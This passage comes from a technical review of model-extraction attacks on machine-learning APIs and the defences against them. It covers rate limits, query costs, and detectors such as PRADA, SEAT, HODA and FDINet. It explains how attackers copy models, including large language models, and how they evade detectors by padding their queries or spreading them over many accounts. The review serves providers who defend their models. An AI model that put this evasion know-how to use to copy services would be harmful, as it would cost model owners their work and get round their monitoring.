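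Most attackers instead want a working model, which they get by fine-tuning a smaller model on text generated by the large model. *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared six ways of doing this. The target was Llama 3.3, an open model with 70 billion parameters, and each substitute started as Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. After 1,000 queries, the substitutes' average scores on six standard tests of reasoning and knowledge ranged from 55.8% to 61.1%.

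They then ran four of the attacks with 100, 1,000 and 10,000 queries. More queries did not reliably help. Test scores stayed level for one attack, rose slightly for another and fell for two. The two attacks whose scores did not fall produced text that was much less like the target's after 10,000 queries than after 100.

The substitutes were already capable chat models from the same family as the target, and the main results do not include their scores before the attack, so much of the 61% may have been there from the start. The results therefore do not show that 100 queries are enough to copy a language model. The companies behind the campaigns that Anthropic reported collected millions of answers, so they presumably expected more from those answers than these tests measure.

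The content of each answer also mattered. One of the six attacks kept only the short final answers from the target's text. Its copy matched the best copy on average, but solved 77% of grade-school maths problems, against 85% for a copy trained on complete responses. The missing worked steps are a likely reason. If so, a provider can make each query less useful to an attacker in subjects such as maths by hiding the model's detailed reasoning, without changing any query limit.

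### How long a ceiling delays an attack

The minimum time for an attack is

time = queries needed / (limit per client × number of clients)

With a limit of 1,000 queries a day per client, an attacker who needs 100,000 answers takes 100 days with one client, 10 days with 10 clients and one day with 100. The table applies the same limit to some of the budgets above.

| What the attacker wants | Queries | 1 client | 10 clients | 100 clients |
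|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy of a logistic regression with 20 features | 21 | first day | first day | first day |
| Photo classifier, 73% agreement | 1,000 | 1 day | first day | first day |
| Photo classifier, 92% agreement | 45,000 | 45 days | 5 days | first day |
| Photo classifier without real images, 75% accuracy | 2 million | 5.5 years | 200 days | 20 days |
| Photo classifier without real images, 85% accuracy | 10 million | 27 years | 2.7 years | 100 days |

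The ceiling works best against attackers who have no data of their own. Nguyen and colleagues completed their 10-million-query attack in 4.4 hours, or about 630 queries a second, because their laboratory setup had no rate limit. They suggest that providers could set rate limits with their 2-million-query result in mind, but believe that attackers can easily get around such limits by spreading the queries over several accounts.

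Published limits for language models allow much faster collection. On Anthropic's lowest standard tier, a client can send the one-cent queries of the earlier example at 800 a minute. At that rate, 100,000 answers would take 125 minutes, but the monthly spending cap stops the client after 50,000, so the attack needs two monthly allowances. If the cap resets on the first of the month, an attacker who starts on the last evening of a month could finish by the next morning. Two clients, using one monthly allowance each, could finish in about an hour.

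A provider can also rearrange the formula to find the limit that would produce a given delay. To make an attacker with 100 clients take a year to send 100,000 queries, the provider would have to limit each client to 2.7 queries a day.

### What the answers cost

Using more clients shortens the time needed to collect the answers but doesn't change their total price. In 2016, Amazon charged $0.0001 per prediction, so 100,000 predictions would have cost $10 and 10 million, $1,000. At one cent each, the price in the language-model example, those quantities would cost $1,000 and $100,000. The attacker also pays for computing and perhaps for extra accounts.

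Attacks on real services have cost little. According to *Privacy Inference Attacks and Defenses in Cloud-based Deep Neural Network* (2021), an attack called Knockoff Nets needed only $30 of queries against a real service. *Can't Hide Behind the API* (2024) describes copying commercial embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers for search. The queries cost about $88 for OpenAI's model and $68 for one from Cohere, and the whole project cost less than $300.

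Higher prices discourage copying less than these sums suggest. Tramèr and colleagues point out that a user who wants more predictions than it takes to extract the model has a financial reason to extract it. If copying takes 1,150 queries and the user expects to make 50,000, a good copy saves about 98% of the fees at any price per query. A higher price may still deter someone considering building a model independently or buying from a competitor, because it makes extraction more expensive relative to those alternatives.

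A provider can also require proof of work, which means a client's computer must solve a puzzle to get an answer. The 2022 paper on calibrated costs takes this approach. The provider can set harder puzzles for queries that seem to reveal more about the model. This spares ordinary customers most of the extra computation, but only if the provider can tell their queries from an attacker's, which is the same problem a detector has to solve.

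### Choosing a kind of cap

A per-minute limit protects the servers but is a clumsy defence against copying. Spreading 1,000 queries evenly over a day allows about 0.7 a minute, so a person would need 43 minutes to check 30 photographs. A daily or monthly quota slows a long attack just as much and still allows short bursts.

Only a lifetime cap firmly limits how much one client can collect, but loyal customers eventually reach it. A customer who sends 100 queries a day uses up a cap of 10,000 in 100 days. Lifetime caps therefore suit free trials and demonstrations, where the provider expects people to leave or sign a contract.

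Tiers based on spending give higher limits to clients who have paid more. This suits growing businesses, but payment is weak evidence of honesty when $500 of credit is enough to reach OpenAI's highest standard tier. A spending cap also does little against very small queries. Carlini and colleagues spent $4 on up to 20 million of them, so even a $100 cap would not have interrupted their attack. A provider with a spending cap therefore needs a limit on the number of answers as well.

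Lower limits for new clients make new accounts less useful to an attacker without affecting established customers. If each new client may send 100 queries a day in its first month, an attacker with 100 new accounts needs ten days to collect 100,000 answers. With a limit of 1,000 queries a day, the same attacker would need one day. An attacker can also open accounts early and let them age, so the limit should depend on a record of normal use as well as on the account's age. For a public service, combining this cap with a monthly quota seems the best compromise, because most of the inconvenience falls on the clients the provider knows least about.

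All of these caps also restrict honest customers. An online shop that classifies 5,000 product photographs a day sends 100,000 queries in 20 days. An attacker who needs 100,000 queries and has 100 accounts sends only 1,000 from each. To stop that attacker, the provider would have to set a lifetime cap below 1,000 queries per account, which the shop would reach within five hours. Since no single cap can stop the attacker without also stopping the shop, the provider has to find out which accounts belong together or make extra accounts hard to get.

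### When a low ceiling is right

A low ceiling makes sense when the provider knows its clients and they need few answers. A company might license a model for reading X-rays to ten clinics, each of which sends about 40 scans a day. A cap of 60 a day per clinic would rarely interfere with their work. One clinic would need about four and a half years to collect 100,000 answers, and all ten working together would need 167 days. The company signs a contract with each clinic, so an outsider can't get access by registering an email address. The cap would still let a clinic collect 1,000 answers in 17 days, so it protects better against a close copy than a rough one.

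Small models need low ceilings because few queries are enough to copy them. Suppose mortgage brokers each check about 20 applications a month against a lender's linear model, which returns only "accept" or "reject". If the lender capped each broker at 30 queries a month, one broker would need more than two years to send the 827 queries that Tramèr and colleagues used on average against such models. If the model had 20 features and returned probabilities, the broker could copy it in the first month.

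## Judging one client by the spacing of its queries: the PRADA detector

PRADA compares each of a client's queries with that client's earlier ones and raises an alarm when the distances between them look artificial. A query cap only counts the queries. Juuti and colleagues released a draft of the PRADA paper in 2018 and published the final version in 2019. *HODA* (Sadeghzadeh, Sobhanian and colleagues, 2021) describes PRADA as the first detector proposed for the extraction of deep neural networks. PRADA's results are a main source of the belief that a provider can catch an attacker after a few hundred queries.

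PRADA tests whether a single set of numbers, the distances between one client's queries, follows a bell curve. At least one later survey wrongly describes this test as maximum mean discrepancy, which measures how much two sets of data differ and is used by a different detector, VarDetect.

### Why distances between queries are informative

A digit image of 28 by 28 pixels is a list of 784 numbers, so it can be treated as a point in a space with 784 dimensions. The distance between two images x and y is then

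d(x, y) = √((x₁ − y₁)² + … + (x₇₈₄ − y₇₈₄)²)

For two unrelated images, the sum under the square root has hundreds of terms of varying size. Sums of many roughly independent terms tend to follow a normal distribution, or bell curve. Neighbouring pixels in a real image are not independent, so the fit is only approximate, but PRADA relies on ordinary clients' distances being reasonably close to normal.

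Synthetic queries break this pattern. Many attacks make a new input by changing every pixel of an old one by the same small amount, up or down. If that amount is 0.1, the new image lies √784 × 0.1 = 2.8 from the old one, whatever the picture shows. After a few dozen such queries, a chart of the client's distances has a tall, narrow spike at 2.8.

### The algorithm

PRADA keeps a separate record for each client. When a new input arrives, the detector goes through these steps:

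1. The model assigns the input to a class, such as the digit 7.
2. PRADA measures the distance from the new input to each stored input from the same client that the model also classed as a 7. It keeps only the smallest distance, d_min. The client's first 7 has nothing to be compared with, so it produces no distance.
3. PRADA adds d_min to a list D, which holds the client's distances for all classes together.
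4. If d_min is above a threshold for that class, PRADA stores the input for later comparisons. The stored inputs form the growing set. The threshold is the mean of the smallest distances between inputs already in the set, minus one standard deviation.
5. Once D contains more than 100 distances, PRADA sets aside any that lie more than three standard deviations from the mean.
6. PRADA calculates a score, W, for how closely the remaining distances fit a normal distribution.
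7. If W is below a chosen value δ (delta), PRADA raises an alarm. Otherwise, it repeats the test after the next query.

The growing set saves memory by leaving out inputs very close to stored ones, which would add little to later comparisons. Removing outliers keeps a few odd images from making an honest client look suspicious. A spike usually remains after this step, because a value that makes up a large share of the list cannot be many standard deviations from the mean.

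W is the statistic of the Shapiro-Wilk test, a standard test of whether numbers come from a normal distribution. For n distances,

W = (a₁d₍₁₎ + a₂d₍₂₎ + … + aₙd₍ₙ₎)² / ((d₁ − d̄)² + (d₂ − d̄)² + … + (dₙ − d̄)²)

Here d₍₁₎ is the smallest distance, d₍₂₎ the next smallest and so on, and d̄ is the mean. The constants a₁ to aₙ depend only on n and reflect how far apart n sorted values from a normal distribution should be. According to Real Statistics' *Shapiro-Wilk Expanded Test*, W is the square of the correlation between these constants and the sorted distances, so it lies between 0 and 1. A spike produces a run of nearly equal values where a normal sample would keep rising, which lowers the correlation.

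Juuti and colleagues tried two other tests of normality as well and chose this one.

If a client's inputs cover all ten digits, ten of them produce no distance, so PRADA's first test comes at the 111th query.

### A small example

Suppose the growing set for the digit 7 has smallest distances of 8, 8, 12 and 12. Their mean is 10 and their standard deviation is 2, so the threshold is 10 − 2 = 8. If a new 7 is 9 away from its nearest stored neighbour, PRADA adds 9 to D and stores the image in the growing set. If it is only 2 away, PRADA adds 2 to D but does not store the image.

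Now take two clients with ten distances each. PRADA would wait for more than 100, but the calculation is the same.

| Client | Distances, sorted | Mean | W |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary customer | 5, 7, 8, 9, 10, 10, 11, 12, 13, 15 | 10 | 0.996 |
| Attacker who has begun sending synthetic images | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 8, 10, 11, 13 | 5.4 | 0.74 |

For ten values, the constants are 0.5739, 0.3291, 0.2141, 0.1224 and 0.0399 for the five largest, in descending order, and the same numbers with a minus sign for the five smallest. The top of the formula can therefore be worked out from the gaps between pairs: largest minus smallest, second largest minus second smallest, and so on. For the customer, these gaps are 10, 6, 4, 2 and 0:

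0.5739 × 10 + 0.3291 × 6 + 0.2141 × 4 + 0.1224 × 2 + 0.0399 × 0 = 8.81

The square of 8.81 is about 77.7. The squared differences from the mean add up to 78, so W = 77.7 / 78 = 0.996.

The attacker's gaps are 11, 9, 8, 6 and 0. Their weighted sum is 11.72, which is 137.4 when squared. The squared differences from the mean add up to 186.4, so W = 137.4 / 186.4 = 0.74. With δ at 0.96, a value Juuti and colleagues used for their digit model, PRADA would flag the attacker but not the customer.

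### Why PRADA needs its own threshold

In ordinary statistics, a researcher rejects normality when W falls below a cut-off that depends on the number of values. With the usual 5% error rate, the cut-off is about 0.975 for 100 values and 0.997 for 1,000. A test with more data can detect smaller departures from a bell curve.

Those cut-offs would eventually flag a large share of busy honest clients, because their distances are only roughly normal, partly since each one is the smallest of many. PRADA therefore uses W only as a score. Juuti and colleagues suggest running the detector for a training period in which all queries are known to be benign, then choosing the highest δ that causes no false alarm.

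How well the threshold works therefore depends on the traffic from the training period. If a shop's customers send product photographs during that period and video frames a year later, the threshold may not suit the new queries. PRADA also repeats its test after every query, which gives each client many chances to trigger a false alarm.

### The test on digits and traffic signs

Juuti and colleagues tested the detector on the two classifiers they had attacked, one for handwritten digits and one for traffic signs. They replayed four attacks, one query at a time, in the original order:

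- An earlier attack by Papernot and colleagues starts with real images and makes small changes to them, guided by the substitute model.
- The random-target attack, designed by Juuti and colleagues, also starts with real images but changes each one towards a randomly chosen wrong class.
- The colour attack, also theirs, changes the colours of real images at random. They used it only on the traffic signs.
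- Tramèr's attack uses no real images. It starts with random pixel patterns and then searches between them for the boundaries between classes.

The PRADA paper measured false alarms by simulating 30 benign clients, each sending 6,000 images. Some images came from the two models' own data sets, and others were American postal digits and Belgian traffic signs, included so that the benign traffic did not always resemble the training data.

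On the digit model, PRADA flagged the Papernot and random-target attacks after 120 to 140 queries. On the traffic-sign model, most alarms came after 430 to 550 queries. Tramèr's attack took more than 5,000 queries to detect on either model. Its opening queries are random points, and the distances between them are close to normally distributed, so PRADA has little to detect at first.

PRADA never detected the random-target attack on traffic signs at the lower settings of δ, where it needs stronger evidence to raise an alarm. It did detect the attack with δ at 0.94. The miss was serious because this attack produced the traffic-sign copy whose adversarial examples most often fooled the original model.

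The 30 clients were also simpler than real ones. Each drew its images from a single data set, while a real customer may run several products through one account. Software that resends an image after a network error would add a distance of zero whenever PRADA had stored the first copy, and many of these zeros could create a spike. A provider could avoid this false alarm by ignoring exact duplicates, but it would have to check its own logs for other causes of false alarms.

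### How much the attacker has by the time of the alarm

All three attacks that use real images began with ten per class, or 100 for the digits and 430 for the 43 kinds of traffic sign. Juuti and colleagues measured each copy after those first queries and again at the end of the full attack. Most alarms came soon after the real images ran out, so the first measurement is a fair estimate of how good the attacker's copy would be if the provider closed the account as soon as the alarm was raised.

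| Model and attack | Agreement after real images only | Agreement after full attack | Adversarial examples that work after real images only | Adversarial examples that work after full attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, Papernot | 40.0% | 95.1% | 1.2% | 10.6% |
| Digits, random-target | 82.9% | 97.9% | 6.5% | 39.3% |
| Signs, Papernot | 4.8% | 16.9% | 2.4% | 41.1% |
| Signs, random-target | 32.0% | 47.6% | 16.9% | 84.8% |
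| Signs, colour | 32.0% | 62.5% | 16.9% | 27.5% |

An early alarm would prevent nearly all of the random-target attack's queries to the digit model but only a small part of the copying, because the copy's agreement with the original model was by then already within 15 percentage points of its final level.

PRADA would do much more against an attacker who wanted adversarial examples. When the alarm went off, 6.5% of the adversarial examples made on the digit copy worked, compared with 39.3% at the end of the attack. On the traffic signs, lower settings of δ would have raised the alarm too late or not at all for the random-target attack, but a δ of 0.94 would have kept the success rate near 17% instead of 85%. These results suggest that PRADA is more useful for protecting a safety system from manipulation than for keeping a simple classifier from being copied.

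### Why the alarm follows the first synthetic images

The 2018 draft instead tracked how fast the growing set expanded and raised an alarm when the rate changed abruptly. An ordinary client's set grows steadily, while an attacker's stops growing when a run of synthetic images lands close to stored ones. In the draft's digit test, attackers had 50 real images instead of 100. Comparing the two versions shows how closely the timing of the alarm follows the number of real images. The table leaves out Tramèr's attack, which uses no real images, and the cases that the final version missed.

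| Version | Model | Real images sent first | Queries at the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 draft | Digits | 50 | 70 to 71 |
| Final version | Digits | 100 | 120 to 140 |
| 2018 draft | Traffic signs | 430 | 448 to 452 |
| Final version | Traffic signs | 430 | 430 to 550 |

On the digits, the alarm came 20 to 40 queries after the attacker switched to synthetic images in both versions. The traffic-sign attackers sent several times as many queries before the alarm, mainly because they had more real images to send first. The figure of "a few hundred queries" therefore depends largely on how many real images the researchers gave the attacker.

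An attacker with more real images would go unnoticed for longer and learn more in the meantime. PRADA would have had no spike to detect in the experiment where 500 real digit images alone gave 93% agreement.

A long record also weakens the signal once synthetic images appear. If a client has 90 ordinary distances, 20 artificial ones make up 18% of the list. With 1,000 ordinary distances, the same 20 make up 2% and change W much less. The same applies to an established customer who starts copying the model after months of normal use. Scoring only a client's recent distances would reduce this problem, but each score would use less data.

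### Attacks that use only real images

Many attackers don't need synthetic images, because the internet offers millions of real ones. *Extraction of Complex DNN Models* (Atli, Szyller and colleagues, 2019) studied Knockoff Nets, an attack that sends the target model photographs from a public collection. Four of the five researchers had also worked on PRADA. The team wrote that PRADA protects against specific attacks with synthetic queries and was not designed to detect Knockoff Nets.

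The attack worked well against several models. With 100,000 photographs from ImageNet, the copy of a traffic-sign classifier was 94.8% accurate, compared with 98.1% for the original. This result depended on both networks starting from the same kind of freely available pre-trained model. When the researchers attacked a small traffic-sign network trained from scratch, which was closer to the one in the PRADA test, the copy was only 54.5% accurate, compared with 91.5% for the original.

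Sadeghzadeh and colleagues compared the two kinds of attack on a CIFAR-10 classifier that was 94.4% accurate. Each attacker could make 50,000 queries and see its output probabilities.

| Attack | Source of most queries | Accuracy of the copy |
|---|---|---|
| Papernot | Synthetic images | 41.0% |
| An improved version from the PRADA paper | Synthetic images | 43.3% |
| Knockoff Nets, first photo collection | Real photographs | 79.9% |
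| Knockoff Nets, second photo collection | Real photographs | 78.9% |

On a harder task with 100 categories, the synthetic attacks reached 16% to 19%, and the attacks with real photographs reached 51% to 60%. PRADA was built to catch only the synthetic attacks, which were much less effective on these models. A provider of a photo classifier that tests PRADA only against synthetic attacks could therefore get excellent detection figures but miss the attacks most likely to cause it losses.

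PRADA can still find some trace of an attack that uses real photographs. *D-ADD* (2025), a paper on another defence, compared PRADA's scores for benign clients with those for Knockoff Nets attackers who queried one classifier with clothing images and another with photographs from other categories. It reports that the attackers' scores were lower, as they should be, but only slightly. A threshold high enough to catch the attackers would therefore also flag many customers.

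If the attacker's images come from the same source as the customers' images, even that gap should disappear, and a distance test would have no difference to detect. Atli and colleagues concluded that an attacker who knows the model's task and has enough such data is "virtually undetectable", even by their own detector.

### False alarms on repeated road signs

PRADA can also mistake ordinary use for an attack. When Juuti and colleagues tested it, sequences of photographs of the same road sign caused false alarms. The traffic-sign data set contains up to 30 successive pictures of one sign, taken from different distances and angles, and these lie close together, much as synthetic variations on a single image do.

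For some products, this is the normal pattern of use. A car approaching a stop sign photographs it many times within seconds, so nearly every honest client of a driving model would send such sequences. A provider could lower δ until these sequences no longer triggered alarms, but PRADA missed the random-target attack at the lower settings.

Juuti and colleagues conclude that the threshold δ has to suit the particular use of the model. For a model used in a car, that means calibrating on recordings of real journeys. Calibrating on photographs drawn at random from the same collection would make honest queries look more varied than they are and lead the provider to set δ too high.

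### Memory and computing

PRADA has to store many of each client's inputs. After 6,000 queries, the growing set for a simulated client querying the digit model contained 1,804 or 3,374 images, depending on the data set, and took up 1.0 or 1.9 megabytes. For clients querying the traffic-sign model, it contained just over 3,000 images and took up 28 to 30 megabytes. Juuti and colleagues consider this reasonable, since a server handling a few hundred clients at once would need a few gigabytes.

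PRADA is harder to run for a large public service. At 30 megabytes each, 100,000 clients would need 3 terabytes of storage, and larger images would need more. Each client's stored set grows more slowly as its history lengthens, but the algorithm does not limit the set's size. PRADA also compares each new query with every stored input of its class, which means about 340 comparisons if 3,374 stored digits are spread evenly over ten classes. Sadeghzadeh and colleagues describe their detector as more scalable than PRADA.

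Storing the inputs may be a problem. A hospital might accept a service that reads an X-ray and deletes it, but refuse one that keeps thousands of its patients' X-rays to check whether someone is copying the model.

### What it costs to avoid an alarm

Juuti and colleagues also estimated how many extra queries an attacker would need to keep W above the threshold, assuming the attacker knew the whole algorithm and the secret value of δ. These extra queries would not improve the copy.

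| Model | Attack | Useful queries | Additional queries | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Papernot | 1,600 | 14,274 | 890% |
| Digits | Random-target | 1,600 | 4,764 | 300% |
| Digits | Tramèr | 10,000 | 79,980 | 800% |
| Traffic signs | Papernot | 6,680 | 41,160 | 620% |
| Traffic signs | Random-target | 6,680 | 19,986 | 300% |
| Traffic signs | Colour | 6,680 | 39,972 | 600% |
| Traffic signs | Tramèr | 10,000 | 99,990 | 1,000% |

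An increase of 300% to 1,000% means the attacker sends four to eleven times as many queries. The researchers call the estimate a lower bound. They calculated which distances would hide the attack but did not produce images with those distances, and several attempts to do so failed.

The estimate applies to only one way of avoiding the alarm. The random-target attack on traffic signs needed no extra queries to escape the lower thresholds. The researchers also expect that an attacker could change the synthetic images themselves to look less suspicious, though this might make the copy worse.

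The effect of the additional queries depends on the provider's prices and caps. For the Papernot attack on the digit model, they raise the total from 1,600 to 15,874. At Amazon's 2016 price of $0.0001 per prediction, the bill would rise from 16 cents to $1.59, which is too little to deter an attacker. With a cap of 1,000 queries a day, however, one client would need 16 days instead of two. A detector that an attacker can avoid by sending more queries is therefore still worth running alongside a cap, because a single client would need several times as long to finish the attack.

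This benefit disappears if the attacker has enough accounts. PRADA examines one account at a time, like most of the detectors listed in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (2026). *FlowGuard* (2026) found that PRADA failed against many coordinated accounts.

### Where "a few hundred queries" comes from

Later papers have turned PRADA's results into a general claim about monitoring. Oliynyk and colleagues, for example, cite only PRADA when they write that monitoring can cut off suspicious clients "after as little as 100 queries".

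The final version of PRADA starts testing at roughly 100 queries. Its earliest reported alarm came at 120 queries, in an attack that had switched to synthetic images after 100. The 2018 draft raised alarms at 70 queries, but against attackers with half as many real images. Neither version caught Tramèr's attack within 1,000 queries. A provider can't tell from the alarms at 70 and 120 queries when PRADA would catch an attacker who sends only real photographs.

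The test shows that a provider can recognise certain synthetic attacks on small image classifiers very early if the attacker has few real images and uses one account. It does not support a general query budget of 100, or even a few hundred, for attackers on other models. The figure is especially doubtful for language models, because Liu and colleagues found that PRADA missed most attack windows in several of their tests on language-model traffic.

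PRADA's assumptions fit best when the model runs inside a device, such as a car's camera system, and protected hardware hides its parameters. All queries then come through one client, so the attacker cannot spread them over new accounts, and the device needs to store only one query history. The 2018 draft recommended PRADA especially for such models. The manufacturer would still have to set the threshold so that a car waiting at a stop sign does not set off the alarm.

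## Other signals of extraction, from images to chat traffic

PRADA works only when an attacker's synthetic inputs lie unusually close together. Researchers have since looked for signs that depend less on how the attacker makes the queries. Most of their detectors protect image classifiers, and several did worse when other teams tested them. A 2026 detector for language models compares whole batches of queries with ordinary traffic.

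### How much a client could have learned

*Model Extraction Warning in MLaaS Paradigm* (Kesarwani, Mukhoty and colleagues, 2017) describes a monitor, older than PRADA, for decision trees sold as a service. A decision tree puts an input through a series of tests until it reaches a leaf, which holds the answer. The monitor estimates each client's "extraction status", the percentage of the tree revealed by the answers the client has received.

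In one version, the provider trains its own copy of the tree on a client's queries and answers, as an attacker would. It then checks how well the copy sorts a set of labelled examples, S, from the model's owner. The yardstick is entropy, which is zero if all the examples in a group have the same label and highest if the labels are evenly mixed:

Entropy(S) = −(p₁ log p₁ + … + pₖ log pₖ)

Here p₁ to pₖ are the shares of the k labels. The copy, T, divides S into one group per leaf. Its information gain is the fall in entropy:

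IG(S, T) = Entropy(S) − Σ (|Sₗ| / |S|) × Entropy(Sₗ)

where Sₗ is the group in leaf l. The extraction status is the copy's gain as a percentage of the original tree's gain.

Suppose the owner supplies 100 loan applications, half approved and half refused, so the entropy is 1 (in base 2). The copy has two leaves. One receives 60 applications, 45 approved, and the other receives 40, 5 approved. Their entropies are 0.81 and 0.54, with a weighted average of 0.70, so the gain is 0.30. If the original tree's gain is 0.80, the client's status is 37%.

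In the other version, the provider records only the lowest and highest value of each feature that the client has sent to each leaf, not the queries themselves. These ranges define a box within the leaf. Every leaf of such a tree is also a box, so two queries in opposite corners reveal the answer everywhere between them. The status is the share of each class's space that the client's boxes cover, weighted by how common the class is. This version works only for numerical features.

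Kesarwani and colleagues tested the monitor on decision trees hosted by BigML, a commercial platform. In one test, ten users each ran an attack that Tramèr's team had designed for such trees. After 1,000 queries from each user, the monitor calculated a status of 28% for a single user, 51% for three users together and 69% for five. There are more than 8 trillion possible groups of five among 1,000 users, so instead of checking them all, the monitor builds a group one user at a time, always adding the user who raises the status most.

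The paper gives no false-positive rate, and the method makes false alarms likely, because a loyal customer who sends thousands of varied queries also learns a lot about the model. *FDINet* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2023) confirmed this with a version for image classifiers that trains a neural network on each client's queries. This version gave high scores to honest clients and very low scores to two attacks that used generated images, although one of those attacks produced a copy of a CIFAR-10 classifier, and the copy's top three guesses included the right label 97% of the time. The score was therefore unreliable both as a sign of an attack and as an estimate of the damage.

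### Pairs of similar queries

SEAT, a detector that Zhang, Chen and Wagner published in 2021, counts pairs of similar queries from the same account. It measures similarity with an encoder, a neural network that turns each image into a list of numbers. Many similar pairs suggest that the client is sending variations on a few images. According to Liu and colleagues, SEAT's developers reported false alarms for fewer than 0.05% of benign accounts across 13 sets of images. They also found that attackers who adapted to SEAT would need 3.8 to 16 times as many accounts.

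Sadeghzadeh and colleagues objected that SEAT would miss attackers who send natural photographs that don't resemble one another. Tests by Yao and colleagues on four image classifiers partly support this. With batches of 500 queries, SEAT flagged 69% to 91% of batches from two attacks that alter real images. For two attacks that send unaltered photographs, it flagged 45% to 65% of batches on three classifiers and none on the fourth, a face classifier. It wrongly flagged at most 4% of benign batches. When batches had only 50 queries, it missed most of them from every attack.

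PRADA did worse in the same tests. With 500 queries, it detected nearly all the altered images but at most 39% of the batches of unaltered photographs. On the CIFAR-10 classifier, it flagged 36% of benign batches but only 28% of those from Knockoff Nets, the attack that uses public photo collections.

### How hard the inputs are for the model

HODA, the detector by Sadeghzadeh and colleagues, measures how unfamiliar a client's images are to the model. A neural network learns over many epochs, or passes through its training data. Its answers for typical images settle early, while its answers for unusual ones keep changing until late in training. HODA works as follows:

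1. During training, the provider saves snapshots of the network. The smaller version of HODA uses five, taken after epochs 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100.
2. When a query arrives, every snapshot classifies it.
3. HODA calculates the query's hardness degree, which is the number of the first snapshot (counting from 0) after which the label no longer changes.
4. HODA adds the query to the client's histogram, a count of how many queries had each degree.
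5. After 100 queries, HODA compares this histogram with one for normal images and raises an alarm if the two differ too much.

Three invented images show how the degree works:

| Image | Epoch 20 | Epoch 40 | Epoch 60 | Epoch 80 | Epoch 100 | Hardness degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear photograph of a ship | ship | ship | ship | ship | ship | 0 |
| Dog in the distance | cat | dog | dog | dog | dog | 1 |
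| Blurred shape | bird | frog | bird | frog | bird | 4 |

HODA doesn't require the correct label, but hardness is closely related to accuracy. In a test with 100 snapshots of a CIFAR-10 classifier, 41% of ordinary photographs had hardness degrees from 0 to 9, and the classifier labelled 99.9% of these correctly. Another 7% had degrees of 90 or more, and it labelled only 55% of these correctly.

Attackers' queries included very few easy images, whether the attackers synthesised their images or took them from another photo collection. The researchers attribute this to the attackers' images falling in regions that the training data covers thinly. Whether an image is easy also depends on the model. Most photographs that are easy for a CIFAR-10 classifier are hard for one trained on the 100 categories of CIFAR-100.

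To compare two histograms, HODA converts the counts to shares and calculates the Pearson distance:

PD(X, Y) = 1 − Cov(X, Y) / (σ_X σ_Y)

The fraction is the ordinary correlation between the two sets of shares, so the distance is 0 if the histograms have the same shape and 2 if they are exact opposites. Here are three invented histograms:

| Queries by hardness degree | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Distance from normal |
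|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal images, per 100 | 60 | 15 | 10 | 8 | 7 | – |
| Ordinary customer | 57 | 17 | 10 | 9 | 7 | 0.001 |
| Attacker | 20 | 15 | 20 | 20 | 25 | 1.13 |

The provider sets the threshold without any attack data. It draws 40,000 random sequences of 100 normal images, averages their histograms, and uses the largest distance between any single histogram and that average as the threshold. For the CIFAR-10 classifier with five snapshots, this gave a threshold of 0.044, so the attacker in the example would trigger an alarm and the customer would not.

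Sadeghzadeh and colleagues simulated 10,000 benign clients and 10,000 attackers for each attack. They also tested PRADA and VarDetect, the detector from *Stateful Detection of Model Extraction Attacks* (2021). VarDetect compresses each image to a short list of numbers and compares a client's lists with those for normal images. The results for CIFAR-10 after 100 queries were:

| Detector | Benign clients flagged | Attackers with synthetic images flagged | Attackers with real photographs flagged |
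|---|---|---|---|
| PRADA | 0.01% | 0% | 0% |
| VarDetect | 0.15% | 100% | 0.7% and 16.6% |
| HODA, 5 snapshots | 0.01% | 100% | 93.8% and 93.9% |
| HODA, 11 snapshots | 0.02% | 100% | 100% |

The last column has two figures where results differed between the two photo collections. This test disadvantages PRADA, which gives no result until about the 100th query. With 500 queries, PRADA detected at least 94% of the attackers using synthetic images, but still under 5% of those using real photographs. Even with only 50 queries, HODA with 11 snapshots detected more than 99% of attackers on CIFAR-10 and 89% to 100% on CIFAR-100.

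When an alarm came after 100 queries, the attacker had only a poor copy of the model. Copies trained on 100 answers to real photographs were 17% to 18% accurate on CIFAR-10, compared with 10% for guessing and nearly 80% for the full attacks. However, these attackers trained their copies from scratch. An attacker who started from a free pre-trained network would probably have a better copy after 100 answers.

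HODA also avoids PRADA's storage problem, because it keeps only five or 11 counts for each client and none of the client's images. But it has to run five or 11 networks on every query, which would take a great deal of computation for a large language model. A language model's answers also have no single label that could settle during training.

HODA's very low false-positive rates depend on honest clients sending images like those in the calibration set. When simulated customers sent photographs of the same kinds of objects from another collection, STL-10, the rate rose from 0.02% to 5.27%. Raising the threshold brought the rate back to almost zero with hardly any loss of detection, but a provider would have to know about these customers beforehand. Even after 4,000 queries, HODA also missed some attackers who hid their photographs among nine times as many normal images, though they had to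 pay for ten times as many queries as they needed.

No independent test has yet settled how well HODA works. Neither Yao and colleagues nor Liu and colleagues included it in their comparisons.

### Distance from the training data

Yao and colleagues' detector, FDINet, also looks for unfamiliar inputs, but needs no snapshots. For each class, the provider chooses 20 to 100 training images that the model recognises with high confidence. FDINet measures how far the model's internal response to each query is from its responses to those images, at five layers. A small second network then labels the query as benign or suspicious, and FDINet averages these labels over a batch.

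With batches of 50 queries, FDINet detected 80% to 100% of attack batches across six attacks and four classifiers. It wrongly flagged up to 4.1% of benign batches for the CIFAR-10 classifier and up to 0.3% for the other three.

These results may somewhat overstate how well FDINet would work in practice. The second network needs examples of suspicious images, and for three of the four classifiers the researchers took them from the same collections as the simulated attackers' photographs, though not the same pictures. A real provider wouldn't know which collection an attacker will use. The collections did differ for the face classifier, and FDINet still caught 84% and 97% of the batches from the two attacks that used real photographs.

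*D-ADD* describes a detector that needs neither extra training nor examples of attacks. It keeps a sliding window of each account's latest queries and compares their average and spread, class by class, with those of the training data. Unlike HODA, it can adjust for a general shift in honest customers' queries, such as the change from CIFAR-10 to STL-10 photographs. It assumes that benign queries resemble the training data more than attackers' queries do. In defense of this assumption, *D-ADD* argues that an attacker with enough of the right data could train a good model without copying one. This argument is less convincing for an attacker who has plenty of suitable photographs but no labels, because the API supplies the labels.

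### Scoring a single chat session

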